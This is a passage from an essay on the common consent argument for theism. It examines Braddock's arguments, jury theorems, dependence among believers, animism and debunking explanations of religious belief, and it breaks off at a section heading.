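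She gives more weight to beliefs common among the people whose thinking each of us most admires. This makes the argument more realistic but also more personal, since it gives people who mostly admire religious thinkers a reason to believe but may give those who mostly admire atheists a reason not to.

### Braddock's two arguments

The most ambitious recent defence is by the American philosopher Matthew Braddock. Braddock (2023), in *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, argues for a High God instead of the perfectly good and all-powerful God of most philosophy of religion, because more people believe in a High God. He compares theism with naturalism, which he defines as the view that there are no supernatural agents. His first argument has three premises and draws conclusions from them in stages:

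1. There is widespread belief in a High God.
2. Widespread belief in a claim is evidence for it, though other evidence may defeat it.
3. So widespread belief in a High God is evidence that there is one.
4. Nothing undercuts this evidence.
5. So it is good evidence that there is a High God.
6. So it is good evidence for theism over naturalism.

Braddock supports premise 2 with examples like Kelly's and an argument from disagreement. If learning that nearly everyone disagrees with you should lower your confidence, he argues, learning that nearly everyone agrees should raise it. He also argues from past experience that we can easily list widespread beliefs that are true, such as that people have hands and that the Earth has one moon, but would struggle to list many false ones.

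This last argument relies mostly on beliefs about things that anyone can check. De Cruz mentions that nearly everyone once believed, falsely, that comets bring disease and that women are intellectually inferior to men. A fair test would look at widespread beliefs about matters as hard to check as the origin of the universe, but nobody has a good record of how often those turn out to be right. Premise 2 is still plausible as a general rule, but past experience doesn't show that it gives much support to religious belief.

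Most critics object to premise 4. Braddock considers three possible undercutting defeaters: that the experts disagree, that unreliable mental processes produce the belief, and that believers copied it from one another. He thinks the third is the most serious.

His second argument does without premises 2 and 4:

1. There is widespread belief in a High God.
2. This is more surprising if naturalism is true than if theism is true.
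3. So it is evidence for theism over naturalism.

Braddock argues that widespread belief in God is more likely if theism is true than if naturalism is true, which means the likelihood ratio is above 1. If naturalism were true, history could easily have gone differently. Christianity and Islam might never have spread, and religions without a High God might have flourished instead. If a loving God wants a relationship with human beings, we should expect belief in God to be common. Natural causes would be at work in either case, but theism adds another cause of belief in God.

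That is a good reason to think the ratio is above 1, but it doesn't show that it is far above 1. If natural causes would probably have produced widespread belief anyway, an additional cause makes little difference. Hunt also worries that we may be fitting our idea of what God would do to what we already know. If there were few believers, they might well have explained why God preferred it that way.

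In the second argument, the reason to expect widespread belief is that a loving God would want to be known. But a High God, as Braddock defines it, need only have created or governed all reality, and an indifferent creator might not care whether anyone believed. So the argument supports a loving God better than a High God in general, even though Braddock's evidence is the number of people who believe in a High God.

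### Whether 90% of people believe in a High God

Both of Braddock's arguments begin with the claim that belief in a High God is widespread, held by around 90% of the world's population. He relies on the sociologist Phil Zuckerman's estimate of about 90% and on a later estimate of 93% from a review by the sociologists Ariela Keysar and Juhem Navarro-Rivera. He also adds up religious affiliations, using an older Pew estimate that 16% of people were unaffiliated.

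Pew's latest count classes 24.2% of the world's population as religiously unaffiliated. That doesn't refute Braddock, because many unaffiliated people believe in God. But about 90% of adults in China identify with no religion, and if the same holds for children, unaffiliated people in China make up about 16% of humanity. Even if every other person on Earth believed in a High God, the total would be 84%. To reach 90%, more than a third of the unaffiliated people in China would also have to believe in one.

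Some of them probably do. Braddock points out that Chinese people have reasons to hide their religion from the state, but Hunt notes that in many countries people have reasons to hide that they have none. Although a third of Chinese adults said they believed in Buddha or a bodhisattva, neither is a supreme creator.

A more realistic estimate would be lower. Christians, Muslims, Jews, Hindus and members of "other religions" together make up 71.7% of the world. If all of them believed in a High God, along with half of the unaffiliated people outside China, believers would make up about 76%. Even that is generous, since it counts the many Swedish Christians who do not believe in God, as well as the Jains and Daoists among the "other religions". Hunt himself estimates that around 80% of people believe in God.

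The 90% figure is higher partly because the sociologists were counting everyone who is not an atheist or agnostic, rather than only those who believe in a supreme creator. Matheson notes that Zuckerman seems to have included people who do not believe in a personal God.

Kelly also questions whether everyone who sincerely claims to believe in God really does. Religious people often behave much like atheists, for instance at funerals, where one might expect believers in heaven to grieve differently. Kelly is still inclined to accept that a large majority believe. Grief at a funeral is weak evidence of disbelief, since people also cry at airports when parting from someone they expect to see again.

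None of this makes the premise false, because Kelly needs only a "strong supermajority", by which he means well over 60%, and most of these estimates are high enough. Braddock's claim that the agreement has held throughout recorded history is harder to defend. Meierding, who also supports the argument, estimates that no more than about 10% of people were theists in the time of Jesus, and no more than about a third in 1800. Meierding calls these estimates very rough, and they cover only belief in an all-powerful and all-knowing being, which is narrower than belief in a High God. But if they are anywhere near right, belief in such a being became the majority view only after 1800.

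Meierding regards the growth of belief in God as additional evidence for God, since false beliefs should have declined as people became better educated. The growth could equally be evidence against a God who wants everyone to believe, because such a God would have left most people in most centuries without the belief.

### Whether the experts disagree

Even a large majority's belief may be weak evidence if the people best placed to judge disagree. Braddock grants that if 90% of people rejected evolution, this would not be good evidence against it, because the biologists who know the evidence accept it. The expertise objection is that belief in God is a similar case.

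Kelly replies that less-informed people can still provide useful evidence, and illustrates this with an urn full of black and white marbles. I watch ten draws, with each marble going back in before the next, and estimate the proportion of black ones. You then watch six other draws and make a lower estimate. Mine is better informed, but I should still lower it. If seven of my ten marbles were black and two of your six were, the best joint estimate is nine out of sixteen, or 56%, instead of my 70%. As more people report on other draws, my ten matter less, even if nobody else has seen as many.

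The television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* is a similar case. Kelly reports that the friends contestants phoned for help were right about 65% of the time, while the studio audience's most popular answer was right 91% of the time. But the audience members voted separately, and each observer of the urn saw different marbles. As Kelly himself stresses, most believers did not reach their belief independently in this way.

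It is also unclear who the experts on God would be. Edwards denies that there are any in the way there are experts on physics or dentistry. Braddock argues that if the relevant evidence includes religious experience, a well-educated atheist has no advantage over his grandfather. If the evidence consists of philosophical arguments, philosophers of religion know it best.

Braddock cites the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, whose results David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014. Most philosophers identified as atheists, but more than 70% of philosophers of religion were theists. Believers can say that these specialists have studied the arguments most closely and that most of them think the arguments favour God.

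Self-selection could explain the same result. Imagine 1,000 philosophy students, of whom 200 believe in God. If 20% of the believers and 2% of the others go on to specialise in philosophy of religion, the field gains 40 believers and 16 unbelievers. About 71% of these new specialists are theists, although nobody has changed their mind. Selection could also lower the share of theists in the rest of philosophy, if religious students often choose theology instead. To find out whether studying the arguments leads people towards belief, we would have to track the same people's beliefs over time.

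Braddock also cites a 2009 survey in which just over half of the members of a large American scientific society believed in God or a higher power. This shows that many well-informed people are believers, but it gives his argument less support than it seems to, because the scientists were much less likely to believe than the general public. In a 2018 survey that Matheson cites, more than 90% of Americans believed in a higher power. Physicists and chemists are not experts on God, but a defender who cites the believers among them as evidence should also take their lower rate of belief into account.

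Matheson also suggests that expert opinion might count against the common consent argument. Most people who have considered the argument think it is a bad one, and if widespread agreement is evidence, their agreement is evidence against it. A defender can reply that many of those critics were rejecting a cruder version, meant to prove that God exists. Their agreement is much weaker evidence against the modest claim that the number of believers should raise our credence somewhat.

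## Why independent judgments count for more than copied ones

Most believers first heard about God from other people, whereas Kelly's quiz audience voted separately. A voting theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785 is a useful starting point for seeing how much this weakens believers' agreement as evidence.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a group that votes on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives Condorcet's two assumptions:

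- *Competence.* Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- *Independence.* Whether one voter is right makes no difference to how likely the others are to be right.

If both conditions hold, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority (considering only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

If three independent judges are each right 55% of the time, all three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8%, so the majority is right about 57% of the time. That is only slightly better than one judge, but the advantage grows quickly as judges are added.

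| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The last column shows a problem with applying the theorem to religion. If people are slightly worse than a coin toss at some kind of question, a large majority of them is almost certain to be wrong. We can't rule this out for questions about God, because we have no record of how often people get such questions right.

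Suppose you have no opinion of your own on such a question. You are 60% sure that people get questions like it right 55% of the time, and 40% sure that they do so only 45% of the time. Then you should be about 60% confident in the majority's answer, whether the crowd is a thousand people or a billion. A bigger crowd can't make you more confident in its answer than you are that people do better than chance on such questions.

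The theorem also requires a question with two possible answers, such as "Is there a High God?" rather than "Which religion is true?" Christians could ask everyone a yes-or-no question instead, such as whether God is a Trinity, but most people would say no.

Even for belief in a High God, the theorem would make the evidence implausibly strong. If 600 of 1,000 independent judges said yes, and each was right 55% of the time, the likelihood ratio in favour of yes would be more than a hundred million billion. Hardly anyone thinks that 1,000 people who do barely better than guessing could settle whether God exists. Warman and De Brasi's *Religious Belief and the Wisdom of Crowds* concludes only that arguments from agreement give theism modest support, which philosophers have underrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating the near-certainty that the theorem implies as a reason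 to doubt its assumptions.

### Shared sources of error

Independence is the assumption that most obviously fails. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make them independent in Condorcet's sense, because the same things may influence them all. Jurors hear the same witnesses and sit in the same hot courtroom. If a witness's convincing lie misleads one juror, it probably misleads the others too.

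Suppose judges face two kinds of question. On 80% of questions the evidence is helpful, and each judge is right 60% of the time. On the other 20% it is misleading, and each is right only 35% of the time. Each judge is still right 55% of the time overall, as before. But with a billion of these judges, the majority would be right on only 80% of questions, and adding another billion would not help, because the same evidence would mislead most of them on the rest.

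A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how quickly shared error uses up the value of numbers. Suppose n people estimate some quantity, such as the weight of an ox, and we average their estimates. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average (a measure of how far it tends to stray) is 1/n of the variance of a single estimate. If each pair of errors has a correlation r, it falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. So the n estimates are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

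n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors (r) | What 1,000 opinions are worth | What a billion opinions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If opinions have a correlation of 0.01 with each other, a billion of them carry about as much weight as 100 independent ones. A correlation that small would be hard to notice. Two judges who are each right 55% of the time would agree on about 51% of yes-or-no questions with this correlation, and on 50.5% if they were independent.

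The table is only an illustration. The formula comes from averaging numbers, and people's answers about God are not numbers. Nobody has measured r for religious belief, and a single r could not describe both a pair of sisters and a pair of strangers on different continents. The formula can also give the wrong answer for votes. In the example with two kinds of question, r is about 0.04. By the formula, a billion judges are then equivalent to about 25 independent ones, who would have a correct majority about 69% of the time, but the billion judges actually have one 80% of the time.

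According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, which uses jury theorems to study majorities among philosophers, neither side of the debate about dependence had tried to estimate how much harm it does. But any positive correlation between judgments that holds across the whole crowd limits how much evidence the crowd's size can add. If belief in God has even a small correlation of this kind, it makes very little difference whether there are one billion believers or six billion.

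### Gurus and copied answers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined the extreme case, in which followers copy whatever their guru believes. Goldman argued that someone who knows this, and already knows the guru's opinion, should give the followers' opinions no weight.

Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose a guru is right about yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, and you start with a credence of 0.5. When he says yes, your credence should rise to 0.8. Then a follower who always repeats his answers says yes too. She would have said so whether he was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of her answer is 1 and your credence should stay at 0.8, even if a million more followers agree. A single independent adviser as reliable as the guru who also said yes would raise it to 0.94.

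Kelly makes the same point with a variation on the example in which nine people answer 138 to an arithmetic problem. If only one of them did the calculation and the other eight copied his answer, from him or from one another, their nine answers provide exactly as much evidence as his alone. If you know you are better at arithmetic than he is, you can reasonably keep your own answer even though nine people disagree with you.

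Kelly thinks religious belief resembles the copied answer in this respect. He says nobody thinks the case for Islam would be stronger if Muslim countries had had twice as many births in recent decades. He considers this the best objection to the common consent argument, and advises defenders to admit that belief in God is much weaker evidence than it would be if billions of people had reached it independently.

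Higher birth rates among believers don't add evidence for a belief, even one we know to be correct. If birth rates doubled wherever schools teach that the Earth is round, the case for a round Earth would be no stronger. More believers who rely on the same sources add nothing to the evidence, but those sources may have been good to begin with. Likewise, the many people in China who grew up without a religion don't make a stronger case against God than a smaller number would.

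Dependence among believers weakens the evidence most when a doctrine is distinctive to one religion. Braddock accepts that belief in a specifically Christian God who is a Trinity comes largely from common historical sources. Over two billion Christians therefore provide little more evidence for the Trinity than those sources do. Several religions teach that there is a High God, but Jews, Christians and Muslims did not reach that belief independently. Christianity began within Judaism, and Islam arose among people who already knew of both.

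### Blind and critical reliance

Some philosophers think Goldman's principle goes too far. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's examples don't make it convincing. Braddock points out that scientists influence one another and jurors discuss a case before reaching a verdict, yet we still take their agreement seriously.

The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey explains such cases by distinguishing two ways of relying on a source. A person may rely on it blindly, as a very young child accepts whatever her parents tell her, or critically, by considering whether it is reliable, watching for reasons to doubt it, and comparing its claims with what they already believe. Lackey calls the second kind autonomous and holds that an opinion formed this way can still count as additional evidence.

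Braddock supports this with three versions of a story about a mathematics class of 20 students, in which you have worked out an answer:

1. Eighteen of the 20 students reach the same answer separately. You should become much more confident in it.
2. Nearly everyone else gives your answer because they copied it from you without thinking. Their agreement should not make you any more confident.
3. Most of the class copied your answer because it seemed to make mathematical sense and because you are good at mathematics. Braddock thinks you should become more confident, and that the few students with a different answer should become less confident in theirs.

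He concludes that only blind copying destroys the value of agreement, and that most adult believers resemble the students in the third version.

The third version is better evidence than the second, but not necessarily as good as the first. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes measuring the difference by how predictable the agreement was. Suppose Beth and Chad are taking a logic exam. If you could be certain in advance that Chad would give the same answer as Beth, his answer adds no evidence beyond hers. It does add evidence if he might have disagreed, and in particular if he would have been more likely to disagree when she was wrong.

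The table applies this to a yes-or-no question that Beth gets right five times out of six. Barnett gives the credences for blind copying and separate work, and also imagines a case in which Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes. The other figures follow from Bayes' rule if we assume that checking never leads Chad to reject a correct answer.

| How Chad reached the same answer as Beth | Likelihood ratio of his agreement | Credence that the answer is right |
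|---|---|---|
| Copied it blindly | 1 | 0.83 |
| Copied it after a check that catches 10% of mistakes | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Copied it after a check that catches 50% of mistakes | 2 | 0.91 |
| Worked separately, and is as reliable as Beth | 5 | 0.96 |

So critical reliance restores some of the weight lost through copying, and a better check restores more. Agreement after a careless check counts for hardly more than blind copying. If Chad always looks over a copied answer but never changes one, his agreement adds no evidence, even if he seems to think carefully about each answer.

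With many copiers, it also matters whether they check in different ways. If 19 students each had an independent 50% chance of catching a mistake, their unanimous agreement would have a likelihood ratio of more than 500,000. But if they all used the same check and missed the same mistakes, the ratio would be only 2, as it is for Chad alone.

People often judge a claim by its source instead of checking the claim itself. Braddock cites the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, whose review of the evidence suggests that we are less gullible than many scholars thought. We notice whether people have been right before, whether they have a reason to deceive us, and how many others agree with them.

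These are sensible habits, but they may give an onlooker little new evidence about the belief. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer because he has looked into her record and found it good. Barnett points out that Chad's research is a reason to trust Beth, but it would be just as good a reason if he had missed the exam. Barnett also imagines Dawn, who asks three reliable friends and adopts whatever answer most of them give. Dawn may well be right more often than any of the three. But once we know what her friends think, her answer adds no evidence, and the same is true of someone who believes in God because most people do.

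A student can check the answer to an equation by substituting it back in, but believers more often check their religion by asking whether it makes sense of the world and of their own lives. Christians and Muslims each commonly find that their own religion passes this test. Since the two religions contradict each other, distinctive doctrines that are false must often pass it. The test might be more reliable on whether there is a God at all, but it is hard to see how we would find out.

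### The reasons believers give

Braddock's main evidence that believers think critically is a survey by the psychologist Frank Sulloway and the science writer Michael Shermer. They asked a random sample of about 1,000 Americans whether they believed in God, and then asked them to explain in their own words why they did or did not. The believers gave these reasons:

| Reason for believing in God | Share of believers |
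|---|---|
| The design, beauty or complexity of the world | 28.6% |
| Experience of God in everyday life | 20.6% |
| Comfort, or a sense of meaning and purpose | 10.3% |
| The Bible says so | 9.8% |
| Faith, or a need to believe in something | 8.2% |
| Upbringing | 7.2% |
| God answers prayers | 6.4% |
| Without God there would be no morality | 4.0% |
| God has a plan for the world | 3.8% |
| To account for good and avenge evil | 1.0% |

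Braddock classes design, experience, the Bible, answered prayers and morality as explanations, experience or testimony. Together they come to about 70%, which he takes as a sign that most believers do not just repeat what they once heard.

However, that 70% includes the 9.8% who cited the Bible. They belong in the other group because they relied on a common source, though they may have thought hard about whether to trust it. Without them the figure is about 60%.

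The survey also doesn't show that the other reasons are what keeps people believing. Sulloway and Shermer asked people why they believed, not how they came to believe. Someone who grew up in a religious family may never have doubted that God exists, and may mention the beauty of the world only when a researcher asks for a reason. Braddock acknowledges that the stated reasons may not be the real ones, but says it would be surprising if they were far off, because religious traditions give such reasons a prominent place. That prominence could equally explain why people mention them, since someone who has heard many sermons about the wonders of creation has an answer ready.

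Even if every answer was sincere and accurate, the believers might not be independent, because people can share a source of error without copying one another. Barnett illustrates this with two methods of telling a chicken's sex, each right 90% of the time. Millions of people judge by how the chicken struts, and one person, Dawn, judges by how it moves its head. The millions say that a chicken is male, and Dawn says it is female. If nobody ever misapplies either method, the millions were bound to agree with one another, even if they never met. Their answers together therefore count for no more than Dawn's, and you should think it equally likely that the chicken is male or female.

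The 28.6% who cited design may be like the people who watched the strut. Each may have seen signs of a designer in the world without anyone's help. But if inferring a designer from order and beauty is a mistake, they all made it. Braddock's other main evidence of independence, an inborn tendency to believe in High Gods, has the same weakness, because a shared tendency can lead everyone to the same mistake, just as a shared method can.

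None of this shows that the believers' reasons are bad. A shared method can be excellent, as multiplication is. But we then have to judge the method itself, because we can't tell how good it is by counting the people who use it.

### Lasting belief

Kelly thinks that dependence weakens the common consent argument, but that religion is not exactly like the copied exam answer. One difference is that although people may first get a belief from their parents, each of them can later give it up in light of experience or reflection, and most of the world's believers have not.

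As Kelly recognises, how much the survival of a religious belief counts as evidence depends on how people hold it. A boy who copies an answer early in an exam and never looks at it again will still hand it in at the end. If most believers are like him, the survival of their belief adds no evidence, but it adds some if many of them have thought seriously about giving it up and would have been more likely to give up a false belief than a true one. Comfort, habit and family ties could keep people from giving up a belief whether it is true or false.

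Kelly also finds the critics' position odd. Sigmund Freud explained belief in God as wishful thinking, and Karl Marx explained it as consolation for a hard life. If copying were the whole explanation, there would be no need for either theory, just as we don't ask what made an answer attractive when 80% of a class copied it from one student.

People hear many ideas and pass on only some of them, so copying alone does not explain why religion is popular. Religion may have spread because it is true, but ideas can also spread because they are comforting or because the people who hold them impose them by force.

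### Whether isolated peoples believe in God or in spirits

The other difference Kelly mentions is that peoples who had little contact with one another arrived at the same belief. If that is right, we should perhaps count separate societies instead of individual believers. That would leave far fewer judgments to count, but they would be closer to independent.

The philosopher Tiddy Smith has argued that such a count favours a different belief. His subject is animism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animism* describes, at a minimum, as the view that some trees, lakes, mountains, animals and other parts of nature are persons with whom we can have social relationships. Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

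1. In nearly every isolated community, in nearly every period, nearly everyone has independently believed that some rocks, rivers, mountains and trees have spirits that can affect events.
2. What nearly everyone in nearly every isolated community believes independently of outsiders is probably true.
3. So there are probably such spirits.

In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Smith cites an anthropological study of hunter-gatherer societies. All the societies believed in spirits, and 79% believed in an afterlife. Only 15% believed in a high god who takes part in human affairs, for instance by answering prayers. Another 24% believed in a god who set up the universe and then left it alone.

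Smith regards the worldwide popularity of belief in God as mostly an accident of history that owes a great deal to conquest and missionaries. He says that converts in the early Islamic empire were exempt from two taxes, and that some people received money or got back confiscated property for converting. A person who converts to save money would do so whether or not the new religion was true, so the likelihood ratio of their conversion is close to 1.

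Not all conversions were like that. The blog post *Invisible Intelligent Power* (2021) objects that Smith conflates coercion, education and the ordinary spread of ideas. Barnett's test helps to separate them. Someone converted by a preacher adds some evidence if they might well have rejected a bad argument, but almost none if they would have believed anything so charismatic a preacher said.

Smith's figures weaken Braddock's case less than they first appear to, because Braddock's definition of a High God includes a creator who has since lost interest. By that definition, 39% of the societies believed in a High God. That is still a minority, so the count doesn't show widespread agreement on one. But it doesn't favour naturalism either, because every society in the study disagreed with naturalism. Smith ends the article by telling atheists that they are "the norm, not the exception" among isolated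 peoples, but the peoples this counts as atheists believe in spirits, such as river spirits, which naturalism rules out.

Even isolated societies may not have formed their religious beliefs independently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animism has been the dominant form of religion since our ancestors first left Africa. If that is right, later societies may have inherited it from the same ancestors, which would make their agreement weak evidence that it is true. And if animism arises from the way all human minds work, isolated societies share a possible source of error even if they inherited nothing.

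Hendricks (2021), in *How to Debunk Animism*, grants Smith's premises but replies that today's lack of belief in nature spirits counts against their existence at least as strongly as the agreement of isolated peoples counts for it. He adapts the argument from divine hiddenness. If nature spirits existed, we would expect them to reveal themselves to people today as much as they did to our ancestors. They would have even more reason to do so now, since we are destroying the places they live in and might stop if we knew about them. If they don't exist, we would expect most people not to believe in them. In his example, if the agreement of isolated peoples makes spirits three times as likely, their present unpopularity makes them at least three times less likely, so at best the two cancel out.

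Smith answers that animism became unpopular for reasons that had nothing to do with whether it was true. Colonial powers suppressed local religions, and foreign diseases devastated the peoples who practised them. Many Māori in New Zealand became Christians, he says, because they thought European medicine drew its power from the cross. He also suggests that spirits may seem silent now because they have cut off relations with people who treat nature as a mere resource. Or they may be communicating as they always did, in ways that city dwellers who spend little time in nature have never learned to notice.

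Finally, Smith now doubts that animism is unpopular. Young children, who make up about a quarter of humanity, tend to treat many objects as having minds, and many Christians and Muslims believe in angels and demons. *Invisible Intelligent Power* similarly objects to both philosophers that people can believe in both God and nature spirits, as many theists have. The post suggests that people everywhere agree on something vaguer, which Hume called "invisible intelligent power" and which could be a god, a ghost or an elf.

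Smith's best point is about colonial history. If colonial pressure would have made most societies drop animism even if it were true, their dropping it is weak evidence that it is false. His explanations of the spirits' silence are less convincing. Hendricks asked for explanations that are likely, not merely possible, and Smith gives little reason to think that river spirits are silent out of resentment.

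A theist could also use Smith's strategy. If city dwellers can fail to notice real spirits, isolated hunter-gatherers can likewise fail to notice a real God, and their lack of belief would be weaker evidence against his existence.

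## How upbringing, growth and psychology explain widespread belief

Conquerors and missionaries spread the largest religions to many of the places where they are now common, but today most believers get their religion from their families. Pew Research Center reports that most people in the world still identify with the religion they were raised in. Critics of the common consent argument think that these facts, together with some features of human psychology, would make belief in God common whether or not God exists. If they are right, they have a debunking explanation of that belief.

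### Births, switching and force

The number of people in a religion changes through births, deaths and switching, the demographers' term for adults leaving their childhood religion or joining another. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's 2025 overview and its more detailed chapter, *Factors driving religious change, 2010-2020*.

| Group | Children per woman, 2010–15 | Left, per 100 who grew up in the group | Joined, per 100 who grew up in the group | Change in numbers, 2010–20 |
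|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 3.1 | about 1 | about 1 | +347 million |
| Christians | 2.7 | 17.1 | 5.5 | +122 million |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 1.7 | 7.5 | 24.2 | +270 million |
| Buddhists | 1.6 | 22.1 | 12.3 | −19 million |

The switching figures cover adults aged 18 to 54. They count moves between broad groups, such as from Christian to Buddhist, but not from Catholic to Protestant.

Islam gained more people over the decade than all other religions combined, and hardly any of that growth came from conversion. Muslims had larger families, and 35% of them were under 15 in 2010, compared with 19% of unaffiliated people. Christianity lost many more people through switching than it gained, but it still grew because Christians also had many children. Extra births add no evidence for a belief, so neither religion's growth in this period is much reason to think it true.

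Changing religion might seem more informative than keeping the one you were raised in, because people who change have usually thought about it. For every adult aged 18 to 54 who joined a religion after growing up without one, 3.2 left religion altogether. An atheist could cite this as evidence against religion.

But far more people grow up with a religion than without one, so far more could leave one than join one. About 24% of people are now unaffiliated, and switching has added 16.7 people to that group for every 100 who grew up in it. That suggests roughly 21% of people grew up without a religion. If so, only about 6 of every 100 people who grew up with a religion gave it up for none, while 7.5 of every 100 who grew up without one joined one. These figures are rough, partly because the Chinese data use the mother's religion as a stand-in for the child's. Still, the ratio of 3.2 to 1 does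 not show that religious people are especially likely to change their minds.

Governments have also made converts by force. Charlemagne, the king of the Franks, went to war in 772 against the pagan Saxons of northern Germany. A law code he issued for them, probably in the 780s, prescribed death for any Saxon who hid to avoid baptism and wished to remain a pagan. It also set fines for parents who did not have a baby baptised within a year.

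A Saxon's baptism under this law was no more evidence for the new religion than a conversion to avoid tax. Later generations of Saxons grew up as Christians, and no doubt most believed sincerely, but their sincerity doesn't provide the evidence that the first conversions lacked. But force can't fully explain the spread of Christianity, because it had spread through much of the Roman Empire over nearly three centuries before any emperor supported it.

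### Seeing agents and design

Upbringing explains how a religion passes from parents to children, but not why nearly every society has believed in gods or spirits. The cognitive science of religion tries to explain this by studying which features of ordinary human minds make religious ideas easy to form, remember and pass on.

One proposed feature of the human mind is a readiness to see agents, meaning beings that act for a purpose. Evolution may have favoured it because missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking the wind in the grass for one does little harm. People with this readiness would sometimes see an agent behind a storm or an illness.

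A 1944 experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel shows how readily people can see moving shapes as living beings. They showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a rectangle with a side that opened like a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely as moving shapes. The other 33 described the actions of living beings, usually people, and many told a story, such as one about two men and a woman.

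The students did not believe that the triangles were alive, though. The experiment shows that people easily describe movement in terms of purposes, but not that this habit leads them to believe in invisible beings, let alone a creator.

A second proposed feature is a readiness to see design in nature. Braddock cites research by the developmental psychologist Deborah Kelemen as evidence that children in different cultures tend to see the world as the work of a powerful designer. He concludes that people are naturally inclined to believe in High Gods in particular. He adds that this inclination produces belief only with some input from the surrounding culture, which can also override it.

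Psychology alone can't explain why people believe in one god rather than another. The psychologist Will Gervais and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich call this the Zeus problem, because people today have the same kind of minds as the ancient Greeks, but almost nobody now worships Zeus. They answer that people tend to believe what the majority and the most admired people around them believe.

The psychologist Ara Norenzayan has proposed a reason why belief in powerful, moral gods became so common. After people took up farming, about 12,000 years ago, they began to live in groups too large for everyone to know everyone else, which made it easier to cheat. On his account, people who thought a god was watching them cheated less, so groups that believed in such gods cooperated better, outcompeted other groups and passed on their beliefs.

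Braddock objects that belief in karma, the idea that good and bad deeds bring their own consequences, could have had the same effect without a god. He also notes that Norenzayan does not claim to have found the only cause. Both points are fair, but a debunking explanation can matter without being certain or complete.

### What a debunking explanation does to a credence

In the earlier example, widespread belief raised someone's credence in God from 0.1 to 0.36, because they thought such belief had a probability of only 0.1 if there is no God. Suppose they now read about the psychology and history of religion, and raise that probability to 0.4. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.25, so widespread belief should raise their credence from 0.1 to only about 0.12.

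They needn't be sure that the debunking explanation is right. If they give it an even chance, the probability of widespread belief without God is the average of 0.4 and 0.1, which is 0.25. The likelihood ratio is then 2 and their credence should be about 0.18, so even an uncertain explanation removes about two thirds of the increase.

A debunking explanation is normally an undercutting defeater, meaning that it removes the support widespread belief gives to God's existence without providing evidence that God doesn't exist. If someone's credence in God was 0.1 before considering widespread belief, the explanation could lower it below 0.1 only by making such belief more probable without God than with God.

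Braddock holds that debunkers must show that unreliable mental processes are the only plausible causes of belief in God, since people might correct for those processes using arguments or trustworthy testimony. The calculation shows that this requirement is too strict.

But debunkers have to explain belief in a High God, not just belief in something supernatural. A readiness to see agents might lead only to belief in river spirits and ghosts. All the hunter-gatherer societies Smith cited believed in spirits, but only 39% believed in a High God. If human psychology alone leads mostly to belief in spirits, the probability of widespread belief in a High God, given that God does not exist, may be closer to 0.1 than to 0.4, unless historical causes raise it.

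Braddock's two arguments are also in tension. One is that believers did not just copy one another, because people are naturally inclined to believe in High Gods. The other is that widespread belief would be surprising without God, because culture could easily have led people to other beliefs. But the stronger the natural inclination is, the less surprising widespread belief would be without God, and the weaker it is, the more believers' agreement must come from shared cultural sources. His best reply is to argue that the inclination itself is more likely if God exists.

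### Whether God could have planted the tendency

The American philosopher C. Stephen Evans, whom Braddock quotes, argues that if God exists, God guided evolution and gave people the qualities they need to know him. In that case, an inborn tendency to believe in God would be reliable. Anyone who calls the tendency unreliable because unguided evolution produced it is assuming that God does not exist, which is the point in dispute.

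Evans is right that discovering a natural tendency to believe in God does not show that the belief is false or that the tendency is unreliable. But this point does not restore widespread belief as evidence. Suppose an old car's fuel gauge reads full, and then you learn that gauges of this model often stick at full. The owner replies that the gauge would also read full if the tank were full. That is true, but the reading is now a poor reason to think there is any fuel. Similarly, the claim that the tendency is reliable if God exists does not help someone trying to find out whether God exists.

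A better version of the reply treats the tendency itself as evidence for God. If, for example, God would give people it with probability 0.6 and unguided evolution would produce it with probability 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a credence in God's existence from 0.1 to about 0.14. If the tendency would make belief common whether or not God exists, the number of believers is no further evidence.

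The case for God then depends on these two probabilities. If a readiness to see agents helped our ancestors avoid predators, unguided evolution might well have produced it. It is also unclear why a God who wanted people to know him would choose a tendency that has led them to so many different gods. A believer can answer that the tendency was meant to give only a vague awareness of God, with other sources filling in the details.

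### The same mistake among people who never met

If a shared psychological tendency is mistaken, it would mislead even people who have had no contact with one another. All over the world, people see the moon as larger near the horizon than high in the sky, though photographs show its size hardly changes. They share this impression because they have the same kind of visual system, not because they copied it from one another.

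Suppose ten isolated societies all believe in a High God. Each was certain to believe if a High God exists and had a 50% chance of believing if none does. If those chances were independent, the probability of all ten believing when no High God exists would be 1 in 1,024. Their agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1,024 and would raise a credence of 0.1 in a High God to 0.99.

Now suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that human minds have a bias that produces belief in a High God everywhere, whether or not one exists, and that without this bias none of the ten societies would falsely believe in one. If there were no High God, there would then be a 50% chance that all ten believed in one anyway. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is therefore only 2, which raises a credence of 0.1 to 0.18. Agreement among a hundred isolated societies would be no stronger evidence, because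 the same bias would affect them all.

### The argument from birthplace

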